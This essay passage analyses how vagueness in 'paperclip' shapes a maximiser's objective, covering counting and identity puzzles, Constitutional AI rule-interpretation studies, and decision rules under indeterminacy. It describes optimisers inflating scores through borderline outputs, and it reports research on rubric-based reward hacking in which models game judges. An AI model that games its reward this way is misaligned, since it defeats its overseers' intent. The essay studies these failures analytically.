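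Critics ask what justifies assuming that each way of making a vague term precise picks out only one candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* gives the reply that we are surer there is one cloud than we are of any premise against it. That seems a fair defence of ordinary speech, but it assumes the correct count, and a programmer needs a rule that produces the count.

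The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams found a further tension. The usual explanation of why heap arguments seem convincing is that people confuse "there is definitely an F" with "there is a definite F". If they do, they should doubt that there is definitely a paperclip on the desk, since no candidate is definitely a paperclip, but nobody doubts it.

A maximality rule comes closer to what a programmer needs. It holds that no large part of a paperclip is itself a paperclip. If "large" is defined broadly enough, this excludes nearly all the pieces inside the one-gram clip. A rule that only forbids one paperclip from lying wholly inside another would be too weak. About 10^29 of the candidates contain exactly 50 of the 100 doubtful atoms, and none of these lies inside another, so they could all count as paperclips. The programmer could tell the machine to count only the outermost candidate, which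 includes every doubtful atom, or he could forbid any two paperclips from overlapping massively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the ban on massive overlap as a simpler alternative to one philosopher's revision of the whole idea of parthood.

### A chain of clips, and a clip made of clips

All these replies can give the right answer for one clip on a desk. The counts below are instead for a chain of 100 linked one-gram clips and for a one-kilogram clip whose thick wire consists of 1,000 linked one-gram clips, assuming that a chain is not itself a paperclip.

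| Rule | Chain of 100 | Clip made of 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identity | 100 | 1,001 |
| Non-overlap | 100 | 1 or 1,000 |
| Supervaluation | 100 | 1 on some sharpenings, 1,000 on others |
| Outermost clip only | 100 | 1 |
| No massive overlap | 100 | 1,001 |

The clips in a chain are easy to count because neighbouring clips touch but share no metal. Counting gets harder if the objective defines a paperclip as "bent steel wire that grips paper", because every unbroken run of links then qualifies. A chain of 100 has 5,050 such runs (100 × 101 / 2). If a run counts only when it isn't part of a longer run, the whole chain is one paperclip, and the machine can raise its score from 1 to 100 by unhooking clips it has already made.

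Ordinary English does little to settle how many paperclips to count in the kilogram clip. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a mountain with two peaks that might be one mountain or two, but that nobody would call three. This suggests that it is wrong to add the large clip to the 1,000 small ones and count 1,001. But C. S. Sutton argues that people count things separately, even when they share material, if their functions are very different. That would support 1,001, because the large clip can hold a thick stack of card while the small ones serve as its wire. David Liebesman thinks that the noun itself shifts between readings. For example, a painting in ultramarine contains one colour, yet every shade of a colour is a colour.

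If the objective permits a count of 1,001, the machine can count the same steel more than once. It could make the tonne into a million clips, build these into a thousand clips of a kilogram each, and build those into a single clip weighing a tonne. The total would be 1,001,001, only about 0.1 per cent more than the million small clips alone. If two clips were enough to make a larger one, repeated pairing would bring the total close to two million. Under the outermost rule, the same building would reduce the score from a million to one, so the machine would keep its clips well apart.

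### Nouns with vague smallest parts

A version of this problem occurs in ordinary grammar. English speakers say "three cats" but not "three rices". In *Mass Nouns, Vagueness and Semantic Variation*, Chierchia attributes the difference to vagueness. Although "cat" has borderline cases, many things are clearly cats and have no smaller cats among their parts. A spoonful of rice is rice, and for some purposes so is a grain, half a grain, or the rice flour in a cake. Nothing determines which of these is the smallest amount that counts as rice. We can weigh rice, but to count it we need a unit such as the grain or the bowl.

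In Chierchia's formal theory, a numeral needs a noun with stable atoms, which are smallest instances that remain so on every sharpening. Vague nouns can have stable atoms. It may be unclear whether a low pile is a heap, but once a context treats it as one heap, no sharpening of that context makes it count as two. He adds that any theory needs a separate rule that the units of a concrete noun can't overlap. Landman (2011), in *Count Nouns*, bases the whole distinction between count and mass nouns on this rule, so that counting is correct only for nouns whose units don't overlap.

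Susan Rothstein drew attention to count nouns whose instances are hard to count, such as "fence" and "twig". Half of a twig may well be a twig, and the fencing around a square field can be one fence or four. On her account, a count noun applies to whatever counts as one in a particular context. A farmer and a fencing contractor can agree on what counts as one fence, but a maximiser whose objective specifies only a count has no such agreement to go by.

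"Paperclip" is at first much more like "cat" than like "rice", because an ordinary clip is one paperclip on every reasonable sharpening. But if a machine turns the tonne into milligram clips, which count as paperclips only on the most lenient sharpenings, none of them is a stable atom. On Chierchia's definition, the tonne then contains nothing that can be counted with a numeral, though it can still be weighed.

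Vagueness may not explain the distinction between mass and count nouns as fully as Chierchia hopes. "Furniture" applies to things with clear boundaries, yet nobody says "three furnitures", so he has to treat such nouns separately. Liebesman has argued that no account of the distinction based on vagueness can work, and Chierchia (2017) replies to his objections in *Clouds and blood*. Whichever of them is right, a machine needs units before it can count them.

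### Three ways of counting over time

"As many paperclips as possible" also leaves open when to count. An objective might count the clips that exist at one moment, such as midnight on 31 December, or all the clips ever made. Or it might count clip-seconds, as LessWrong's definition does.

Suppose a machine has a year and enough metal for a million clips. It can cast them once and leave them alone, or it can melt them down and recast them every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so recasting produces 8,760 × 1,000,000 = 8.76 × 10^9 clips, though never more than a million exist at once. If the work takes six minutes out of each hour, the scores are:

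| Objective | Cast once | Recast hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Most clips at any one moment | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clips ever made | 1,000,000 | 8,760,000,000 |
| Clip-years | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

An objective that counts every clip ever made rewards the machine for melting clips down and recasting the metal. The total is (M/m) × (T/τ), where M is the mass of metal, m is the mass of each clip, T is the whole period and τ is the length of one cycle of casting and melting. Shortening the cycle therefore raises the total just as making lighter clips does. With a cycle of one minute, the total would rise to about 5.3 × 10^11.

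A wire that has the right shape for only a millisecond on its way through a press is a borderline case of a paperclip, whatever it weighs. The minimum duration for counting as a clip ever made is therefore unclear, as is the minimum mass, and a maximiser of that count has reason to make clips close to both minimums.

Scoring by clip-seconds removes the reward for making short-lived clips. Counting clips at midnight also removes the reward for recasting, but it gives the machine no reason to make clips that last until morning.

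### When a clip stops being the same clip

Melting plainly ends a clip, but a machine could claim a new one with less effort by unbending the wire and bending it back. Straightening the wire completely and rebending it perhaps makes a new clip, but opening a loop by one degree and closing it again surely doesn't. The old clip ends somewhere in between, and nobody has fixed where. The machine would use the least effort by opening the wire only as far as the persistence condition requires for the old clip to end.

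Corrosion raises a different question, which is when a clip stops being a paperclip. Suppose a one-gram clip loses a tenth of a gram a year and the borderline range is again 0.7 to 0.3 grams. It is clearly a paperclip for three years and clearly not one after seven. A million such clips add up to between three and seven million clip-years. The number of paperclips that exist at a given midnight between those dates is also uncertain, but the number ever made is a million, because every clip was clearly a paperclip when new.

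Suppose the machine replaces the atoms of a clip one at a time over a year, until none of the original metal remains. There is clearly one paperclip on the desk throughout, so the count at any moment is one and the total over the year is one clip-year. Whether the final clip is the same clip as the original affects only the number of paperclips ever made.

Two possible rules for when a clip remains the same clip give opposite results for gradual replacement and recasting. Under a form rule, a clip survives as long as it keeps its shape without interruption, so gradually replacing its metal leaves the same clip, while recasting it makes a new one. Under a metal rule, clips that exist at different times are the same clip if they are made of the same metal. Gradual replacement then ends the old clip at some point, but recasting does not, provided each clip is recast from its own steel. A machine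 that recasts a million clips every hour for a year has made 8.76 × 10^9 clips under the form rule and a million under the metal rule.

Most people would reject the metal rule for a clip that was melted down and re-formed, but they accept something like it for a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine argued that we cannot tell by introspection whether "same person" means having the same body or having the same memories, because we have never met a case in which the two diverge. A paperclip's form and metal also hardly ever diverge in ordinary use.

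A clip-second objective doesn't need a persistence condition, a rule for when a later clip is the same clip, because it depends only on how many clips exist at each moment. An objective would need one if a clip's value were not proportional to its lifetime, for instance if only clips that lasted ten years counted, or if the objective penalised destroying one.

### Whether identity itself can be vague

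Halfway through the replacement, there may seem to be no fact about whether the clip on the desk is the clip from January. In 1978 the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that identity cannot be vague in this way if the vagueness belongs to the objects themselves.

1. Suppose it is indeterminate whether b is a.
2. Then b has the property of being a thing for which it is indeterminate whether it is a.
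3. The January clip, a, lacks this property, because it is not indeterminate whether a is a.
4. Identical things have all the same properties, so b is not a.

The supposition that the question has no answer has led to a definite answer, that the clips are different.

The usual reply is that the vagueness is in our words. "The clip on the desk now" does not pick out exactly one thing. On some sharpenings it names something that was there in January, and on others something that came into existence later, so "b is a" is true on some and false on others. The argument fails at step 2, which treats b as a single object with a strange property, when what is indeterminate is which object "b" refers to. Lewis accepts this reply and takes Evans to have refuted only the idea that such indeterminate identities come from vagueness in nature. He grants that vague objects can be described consistently,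 but only by giving up the claim that "b is a" lacks a truth value.

Peter van Inwagen locates some vagueness in the world by letting parthood come in degrees, so that a surface atom might be part of an object to degree 0.7. Hud Hudson objects that this makes the problem of the many worse. If a hundred atoms are doubtful parts, there would be infinitely many candidates instead of 2^100, one for each way of assigning those atoms degrees between 0 and 1.

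If Lewis is right, no hidden fact about the steel determines how many clips the recasting machine has made. Its owner has to choose a rule for when a clip remains the same clip, and switching between the form rule and the metal rule changes the score by a factor of 8,760.

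## Whether an objective written as code can be vague

Once an owner has chosen a threshold mass, a way of counting and a persistence condition, a programmer can write them into the machine. Suppose her program adds one to the score for each separate object that passes an automatic shape test and weighs at least 0.1 grams on a scale. The program never hesitates over a small clip, which suggests that vagueness is a problem for people and not for machines. The argument for this view has two premises and two conclusions:

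1. An objective function gives every outcome exactly one number.
2. A system that maximises the function only has to look for the outcome with the highest number, so it has nothing to interpret.
3. Therefore the system's goal is exact.
4. Any vagueness lies in the words people use to describe the goal, such as "paperclip".

A commenter on the LessWrong essay about taking the paperclip goal literally argued that many different goals fit the words "maximise paperclips", but any particular machine has one specific goal, and it doesn't have to work out what the words mean, just as an autopilot doesn't have to work out what an "optimal" flight path is. In another discussion on the site, a writer compared a machine's programming to hunger. People don't ask why evolution made them hungry and then stop being hungry if the reason doesn't seem to apply. An opponent replied that a machine able to reflect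 on itself would have to interpret its own workings, remove any vagueness it found there, and do what its makers had meant.

The hunger comparison better describes a machine with a fixed objective function. Such a machine has a reason to find out what its makers meant only if the function rewards doing what they meant.

### What the objection gets right

The first premise is true by definition, because an objective function assigns exactly one number to every outcome. Anyone who writes an objective function for paperclips has therefore set a sharp boundary for what counts as one, even if the word "paperclip" has none. Three machines with thresholds of 1 gram, 0.1 grams and 1 milligram will make clips of different sizes, but none of them will encounter a borderline case.

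The commenter added that the exactness is not reassuring, because a powerful enough machine that devotes everything to making any version of paperclips will take the atoms of our bodies to do it. All three machines use up the whole tonne and would score higher with a second tonne.

The objection also shows that the lack of an exact definition of a paperclip does not make a paperclip maximiser impossible. Another commenter pointed out that Europe has no exact definition either, and that this would not have protected anyone from Napoleon's armies.

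The conclusion that only the description is vague is harder to accept. It suits a machine whose function is already written and which never has to read natural language. But it leaves out how the programmer should choose that function, and it fits machine-learning systems and systems that take instructions in English much less well.

### What the designer meant

The owner asked for as many paperclips as possible, and the programmer required each one to weigh at least 0.1 grams. If she had required at least two grams, the program would have had a bug, because that is not a sharpening of "paperclip". It is harder to say whether the program she wrote has a bug.

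A supervaluationist will say that "The program counts exactly what the owner meant" is neither true nor false, because it is true on the one sharpening with a threshold of 0.1 grams and false on all the others. The same holds for every other program whose threshold lies in the borderline region. An epistemicist will say that one threshold is right and that the programmer has almost certainly missed it, so either every clip her machine makes is too light or it makes fewer clips than it could.

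The opponent in the LessWrong discussion hoped that an intelligent machine would work out what its makers meant. That would deal with many mistakes. By studying the owner's letters and his stationery cupboard, a machine could learn that he wanted steel clips and not email icons or sawn lumps. But it might also learn that he would accept any clip of a gram, would reject dust, and had never thought about anything in between. His intention would then be as vague as his word. (If the machine asked him for a threshold, his answer would be a new decision.)

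The machine's goal is exact because the owner's intention is not part of the machine. But people call an objective misspecified when it doesn't match what somebody wanted, and if its threshold falls in the borderline region, there may be no fact about whether it matches.

### Boundaries that nobody decided

The programmer chose the 0.1-gram threshold, but if she trains a neural network to recognise paperclips instead, she may not choose a threshold at all. She collects photographs, labels each one "paperclip" or "not a paperclip", and trains the network until its outputs match the labels. The photographs show ordinary clips, staples, coins and so on. None shows a 30-milligram clip, but the network will still return an output for one.

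A maximiser that relies on that output has an exact goal, but nobody chose the weight at which the output changes from "no" to "yes". That weight depends on which photographs she happened to collect, the design of the network and the random numbers with which training began. If one training run puts the line at 20 milligrams and another, with different random numbers, puts it at 60, a maximiser using the first network will make 50 million clips from the tonne, and one using the second will make about 17 million.

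Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries, which past uses fixed in a way too complicated to trace. A trained network has a similar boundary, fixed by its training examples, but an engineer can find it by showing the network one clip after another, a test that epistemicists don't have for English.

The network may instead return a score between 0 and 1. Training then sets the whole curve of scores, again without anyone choosing it. A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because it could come from a blurred photograph of an ordinary clip or a clear photograph of a borderline one.

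Even the handwritten rule is exact only about its inputs, which are readings from a scale. If the scale drifts until it reads five milligrams too high, clips of 95 milligrams will pass the test, although nobody has edited the code.

People can also supply a vague written criterion and let training give it exact boundaries. Developers often have one language model mark another's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria in plain English, and use the marks as the reward in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one method, EvoLM, in which the rubrics become more specific during training, and another, RLCER, which starts with underspecified rubrics and lets them develop.

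This supports the third step of the objection, since the end result is exact in each case, but it counts against the fourth. People used the vague word to label the photographs, so the word helped shape the network's goal as well as describing it afterwards. Because the word left the small clips unclassified, chance determined where the line went.

### Systems that work from written rules

In the squiggle version of the paperclip story, "paperclip" is only what onlookers call the machine's products, whereas in a system that takes instructions in English, the word is part of the input. The best-known example of such a system is Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A language model writes a response, a copy of the model criticises it against a principle drawn at random from a written list, and the model revises it. Later, a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle,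 and these judgments become the training signal. One principle asks for the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a conversation in which GPT-4, now an old model, played a lift operator bound by Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked for the lobby during an epidemic, the model decided to keep them in the lift for their own safety. When later told that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. The model's reading of "harm" led it to opposite actions under the same law.

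A defender of the objection can still say, correctly, that the model's weights, the text of the law and the random numbers used in sampling together compute an exact function. But the owner wrote only a sentence, which yields a different function with each model. If he replaces the model with a newer one, he may change the system's goal even though his list of rules stays the same. Changing "harm" to "physical injury" will probably also change what the system does, which would be odd if the word only described the goal.

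### How far readings of one rule differ

He et al. measured how much judgments of compliance with a rule depend on the reader. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, rewrote them as plain requirements, and drew test scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A panel of five open language models judged whether each response complied with each rule.

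Their measure of disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who return verdict y. With five judges and a choice between "complies" and "does not comply", D is 0 if all five agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios tested. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of scenarios. This is a fairly weak test of disagreement, since a single dissenter is enough. Some of the disagreement must also be about relevance. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, it isn't obvious whether the reply should recognise a right to equality.

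The researchers tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, using twelve strategies from legal practice, such as reading the text narrowly or giving weight to its purpose. They tested these on 5,000 scenarios with the five rules that had divided the panel most. Without these instructions, entropy was at or near its highest for every rule. Most of the strategies lowered it for some rules, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

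The other remedy was to have a language model rewrite the rules until disagreement fell. For this experiment the readers were a single model prompted with each of the twelve strategies in turn, so the results show how far one model's readings converged and say nothing about the panel of five. The fall was large for all five rules tested:

| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
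|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
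| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A recipe for bread doesn't condone torture, but readers can disagree about whether it discourages and opposes torture. So part of the fall may have come from ordinary conversations that trivially pass the new rule. If so, the revision did little to settle the difficult ones. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for the revisions in the table, most found no substantial change of meaning. He and colleagues nevertheless say their procedure does not guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intention.

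One of their two rewriting methods shows why. It rewards a revision for low entropy and for staying close to the original, character by character. Suppose "heavy enough to be a paperclip" is revised to either "at least 10 milligrams" or "at least 90 milligrams". The two revisions differ by one character and both leave little room for disagreement, so they would earn almost the same reward, though the first yields 100 million clips from a tonne and the second about 11 million.

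Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models propose principles to explain people's recorded choices between pairs of AI responses. They then tested whether the principles could reproduce the choices, using three datasets and six models. With the principles held fixed, a language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote over the individual principles only 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

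Much of that gap concerns how to weigh conflicting principles, such as correctness against brevity, and has little to do with vague words. Their comparison of how different models applied a single principle is more relevant here. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed about which response it favoured in roughly 73 per cent of cases. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 80.5 per cent of the time. So of about 27 disagreements per hundred between models, some 20 would have arisen between two runs of one model, and only about seven reflect a lasting difference between models. A model may change its answer because the case is borderline or because its outputs are partly random, and we can't tell which from these figures.

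Rewriting the principles to make them clearer raised the model's agreement with the majority vote to 78.4 per cent, but did not significantly improve agreement between models.

### Which cases to test

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a score for how unclear a rule is, which they call DELTA. They take a set of cases and ask each rater two questions about every case: whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" counts as 1, one who answers the opposite way counts as 0, and one whose two answers conflict counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

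d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the DELTA score is the average of d over all cases. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose thirty people judge whether the rule "keep only paperclips" permits keeping the half-gram remnant of a filed clip. If fifteen say yes and fifteen say no, d is 1. If 27 say yes and three say no, d is 0.36. If each person answers both yes and no, d is again 1, even though nobody disagrees with anyone else. This makes d fit vagueness fairly well, because a borderline case can make one person hesitate as well as make two people disagree.

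Collecting human ratings is expensive, so the researchers also had a language model play the raters. They compared its results with the judgments of real people on 20 campus speech policies, each rated by 30 Americans on 20 cases. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the policies identically. This is a moderate match, and it covers only one field. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was did considerably worse.

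A DELTA score depends on the cases as well as the rule. The rule "keep only paperclips" would score close to 0 on the contents of an office drawer, but it might score close to 1 on a tray of clips weighing 10 milligrams each. An optimiser produces its own cases, and edge instantiation leads it to produce unusual ones. Five judges who agree on how a rule applies to thousands of ordinary conversations may therefore still disagree on how it applies to the outputs of a model heavily trained to satisfy it.

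How a tester asks the question also matters. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) studied the vague expressions "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of". They collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who judged how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs. The 1,089 photographs each contained between 2 and 100 objects. On average, people rated "many" as more accurate the more objects there were, and "few" as less accurate.

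The researchers then tested five models that handle both images and text. When they measured how likely a model was to produce each statement, the best model's probabilities for "many" correlated at 0.52 with the human ratings. When they asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100, two mostly failed to give a number, and the other three mostly gave numbers at or near the ends of the scale. A model's ratings were also unrelated to its probabilities for the same statements. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems.

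They do, however, make it harder to claim that a system simply has whatever specific goal it has. Each model computed an exact response to each prompt. But a model that treats "many" as a matter of degree when describing a picture, and as nearly all or nothing when rating a description, has no single boundary for "many" that could be the exact goal behind the word.

### When every judge agrees

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model returning just one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This bypasses the discussion through which people usually settle or contest a meaning. They apply the phrase to vague words as well as ambiguous ones. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" in 2023 and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible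 is a borderline case, since some passages at least allude to such acts. When the model answers yes or no, nobody can tell from the resulting list that the case was difficult.

People and institutions also settle unclear cases, often arbitrarily. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that a court gives its reasons and others can appeal, whereas a model applies its reading to vast numbers of cases and users tend to take its output as final. They also accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. A machine that counts paperclips must do so because it has to return a number. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the harms they describe occur.

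They object that He and colleagues treat disagreement among judges as a fault to remove, when it may be a sign that several readings are defensible. They argue that unanimity might have been worse, because it would have given the impression that only one reading was correct.

The example of the tonne of steel supports them. Suppose that five judge models decide by majority what counts as a paperclip, and that their thresholds are 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 milligrams. A maximiser will make 100 million clips of 10 milligrams each, the lightest that three of the five accept. The panel splits three to two over every clip, with an entropy of 0.97. Suppose someone then rewrites the rule until all five judges put the threshold at 10 milligrams. The entropy falls to zero, and the maximiser makes the same clips. They are as borderline as before, but there is no longer a split vote to reveal it.

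Judges can easily come to share an arbitrary line. Developers train their models on overlapping data, and sometimes on one another's outputs. If that data happens to contain few pictures of tiny clips, the resulting models may all draw the line in a similar place.

If the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, agreement among language models is good evidence about clear cases, because the models have learned from more usage than any person could read. In a borderline case, though, speakers hesitate or disagree, so a unanimous panel of models would be departing from usage, and only a comparison with human judgments would reveal this. An epistemicist could reply that usage fixes a hidden line and that the models' verdicts may match it. But epistemicists also hold that nobody can know where the line is, so nobody could tell whether the panel was right or shared a mistake.

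A shared boundary can still be useful. Drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, although neither side is correct. Similarly, an owner may prefer five judges whose verdicts he can predict. He would then value their agreement as a convention, not as evidence of what "paperclip" means.

### Training against a vague criterion

If judges have to apply vague criteria, a model trained to please one judge should drift towards answers that only just qualify, or that only that judge would accept. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a way to repair rubrics before training begins, summarises earlier findings that models in training learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declines, and that they also learn to exploit the judge's biases. The same thing happens when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences instead of written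 criteria. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowers the score from a separate reward model that stands in for the true goal.

Some of this is plainly the judge's error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models added long assessments of their own answers, which misled the model grading them against the rubric. Adding a claim that an answer is accurate does not make it more accurate, so a judge that gives a higher mark for the claim is mistaken however "accurate" is made precise.

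Other cases are less clear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a model's answers every 20 training steps with two judges, the one that supplies the reward and a stronger model from a different family. They record the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. A fixed bias in either judge, they note, shifts its scores by a constant, so it can neither create nor hide a widening gap. They take a widening gap as a sign that the model is learning to satisfy the training judge in particular, and as a remedy they propose randomly leaving out some criteria at each step.

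That is right for a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but a fixed difference between two thresholds behaves differently. Suppose the training judge accepts clips of at least 10 milligrams and the stronger judge accepts clips of at least 50 milligrams. Both thresholds are admissible sharpenings. While the machine makes one-gram clips, both judges accept every clip. Once the clips shrink below 50 milligrams, the stronger judge rejects them all and the gap jumps from zero to its maximum, although neither judge has misclassified a clear case. If both thresholds were 10 milligrams, there would be no gap, but the machine would still fill the warehouse with the same borderline clips. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the stronger judge is not the ground truth.

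The usual mathematics has no place for this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

On this model, reward hacking means that training increases the bias term instead of true quality. The equation assumes that every answer has a true quality. If a criterion is vague and an answer is borderline, a supervaluationist would say that the answer's true quality depends on how the criterion is sharpened, so the same score would contain a large bias on one sharpening and none on another. An epistemicist could keep the equation, but could not work out the answer's true quality.

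None of these experiments separates the effect of a vague criterion from that of judge error. They show that quality can fall while the judge's score rises, but this would also happen with sharp criteria if the judge made mistakes or the rubric left something out.

Replacing the stronger judge with a panel of people would help researchers distinguish the training judge's errors from vagueness in the criterion. If the judge passes an answer that nearly everyone on the panel rejects, the judge has made an error. If the panel splits evenly, or its members can't decide, the criterion is probably vague for that answer. Researchers could track both kinds of case during training. If a vague criterion leads an optimiser towards borderline cases, the share of answers that divide the panel should rise even while the judge's rate of clear errors stays the same.

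## How to choose when it is indeterminate which outcome is best

In the running example, the best plan for the tonne of steel depends on which of the three thresholds is used: a million clips of 1 gram, ten million of 0.1 grams or a billion of 1 milligram. A programmer who doesn't want to commit to one threshold can give the machine all three, but she must then also give it a rule for combining them.

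### Rules for combining the thresholds

The most familiar rule is the expected count. The machine multiplies a plan's score on each sharpening by a weight, here one third, and adds the results. A scaled version first divides each score by the best score available on that sharpening, so one-gram clips score 1, 0.1 and 0.001 instead of a million on every sharpening. A cautious machine could choose the plan whose worst score is highest. Or it could calculate how far each plan falls short of the best plan on each sharpening, which decision theorists call regret, and choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The most demanding rule ranks one plan above another only if the first scores higher on every sharpening.

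| Rule | Clips of 1 g | Clips of 0.1 g | Clips of 1 mg | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 10^6 | 6.7 × 10^6 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 1 mg |
| Expected scaled score | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 1 g |
| Worst score | 10^6 | 0 | 0 | 1 g |
| Largest regret | 9.99 × 10^8 | 9.9 × 10^8 | 10^7 | 1 mg |
| Better on every sharpening | unranked | unranked | unranked | none |

The expected count and the regret rule both favour milligram clips because they might yield a billion clips. Making them forgoes at most ten million clips if a stricter threshold applies, while making larger clips forgoes about a billion if the lenient threshold applies. Scaling the scores removes this advantage, and one-gram clips then win narrowly because they score above zero on every sharpening.

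A majority vote among the sharpenings would pick the remaining plan, 0.1-gram clips. This plan beats one-gram clips on two of the three sharpenings. Against milligram clips, it wins on one sharpening, loses on another and ties on the third, where both plans score zero. No other plan therefore beats it in a majority vote. So for each of the three plans, at least one reasonable rule picks it.

### The choice of weights

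The choice that equal weights produce depends on which thresholds the programmer lists, so equal weighting is not neutral. If she spreads the weight evenly over every mass from 1 milligram to 1 gram, clips of 0.1 grams qualify on about 10 per cent of the thresholds. Their expected count is about 991,000, and one-gram clips are best, with an expected count of one million. If she instead spreads the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range (1 to 10 milligrams, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000) gets the same weight, the best clip weighs about 2.7 milligrams.

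In general, the expected count for clips of mass m is

E(m) = (M/m) × F(m)

where M is the mass of metal and F(m) is the total weight on thresholds of m or less. Smaller clips raise the expected count whenever F falls less than proportionally with m. A very small weight on a very low threshold can therefore decide the result.

Suppose the programmer gives a weight of 0.1 per cent to a threshold of 1 microgram and divides the rest equally among the original three. A tonne makes 10^12 clips of that size, so their expected count is 10^9, about three times that of the milligram clips. Any weight above roughly one in 3,000 would give the microgram clips the higher expected count. The regret rule uses no weights, so it switches to microgram clips once their threshold is on the list. The worst-score rule and the scaled rule still choose one-gram clips.

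The programmer could reasonably leave out a threshold of one microgram, since a clip that light would be about a third of a millimetre long. But higher-order vagueness means that the list of admissible thresholds has no exact end. She would have to decide where to stop, and the expected count is extremely sensitive to that decision.

### Which account of vagueness supports which rule

Epistemicists can most easily justify using the expected count. If a hidden threshold exists, its location is an unknown fact, and the machine can treat the three thresholds like three possible results of a draw. It also has no reason to scale the scores, since a billion real paperclips are a thousand times as many as a million. But the weights are hard to find, because nobody can collect evidence about where in the borderline region the threshold falls.

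Degree theorists can reach the same totals if they weight each object by the degree to which it is a paperclip, instead of the probability that it is one. Suppose a milligram clip is a paperclip to degree 1/3 and a 0.1-gram clip to degree 2/3. A machine that adds up the degrees gets 3.3 × 10^8 for the milligram clips and 6.7 × 10^6 for the 0.1-gram clips.

Supervaluationists have more reason to resist treating indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines a voter who may have promised at a party to support a candidate, Mary. If he has forgotten what he said, he faces ordinary uncertainty. But he may remember every word, and how much he had drunk, and what happened may still be a borderline case of promising. He then has nothing left to find out, and philosophers disagree about whether his doubt is the same kind as ordinary uncertainty. Williams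 regards epistemicism as the leading account on which the two are the same, though he thinks it has special trouble explaining why moral concepts are stable.

A supervaluationist holds that "this plan is better than that one" is true only if it is true on every sharpening. This leads to the rule that leaves the three plans unranked. She can still define a statement's degree of truth as the share of sharpenings on which it is true. These shares behave mathematically like probabilities, but it doesn't follow that the machine should multiply clip counts by them. She might also defend scaling by arguing that each threshold defines a different goal, and that the value of a clip counted under one threshold has no fixed ratio to the value of a clip counted under another.

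The worst-score and regret rules come from the study of decisions without known probabilities, and do not follow from any of the three accounts. A supervaluationist who uses them needs a separate argument that indeterminacy calls for the same caution.

### Alpha and Omega

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) gives the most developed theory of choice for supervaluationists. Its main example uses Peter van Inwagen's imaginary machine, the Cabinet. A man named Alpha steps in, and the Cabinet alters him just enough that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who steps out, is the same man.

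Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment. If he pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, including his own future. If he will be Omega, he should obviously invest, and if he won't be, he should spend the money on a party. Williams assigns these values:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Keep the money | +10 | −90 |

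If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and keeping the money would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. When it is indeterminate whether he survives, he may know everything that will happen to every particle of his body and still have no way to combine the columns into an expected value.

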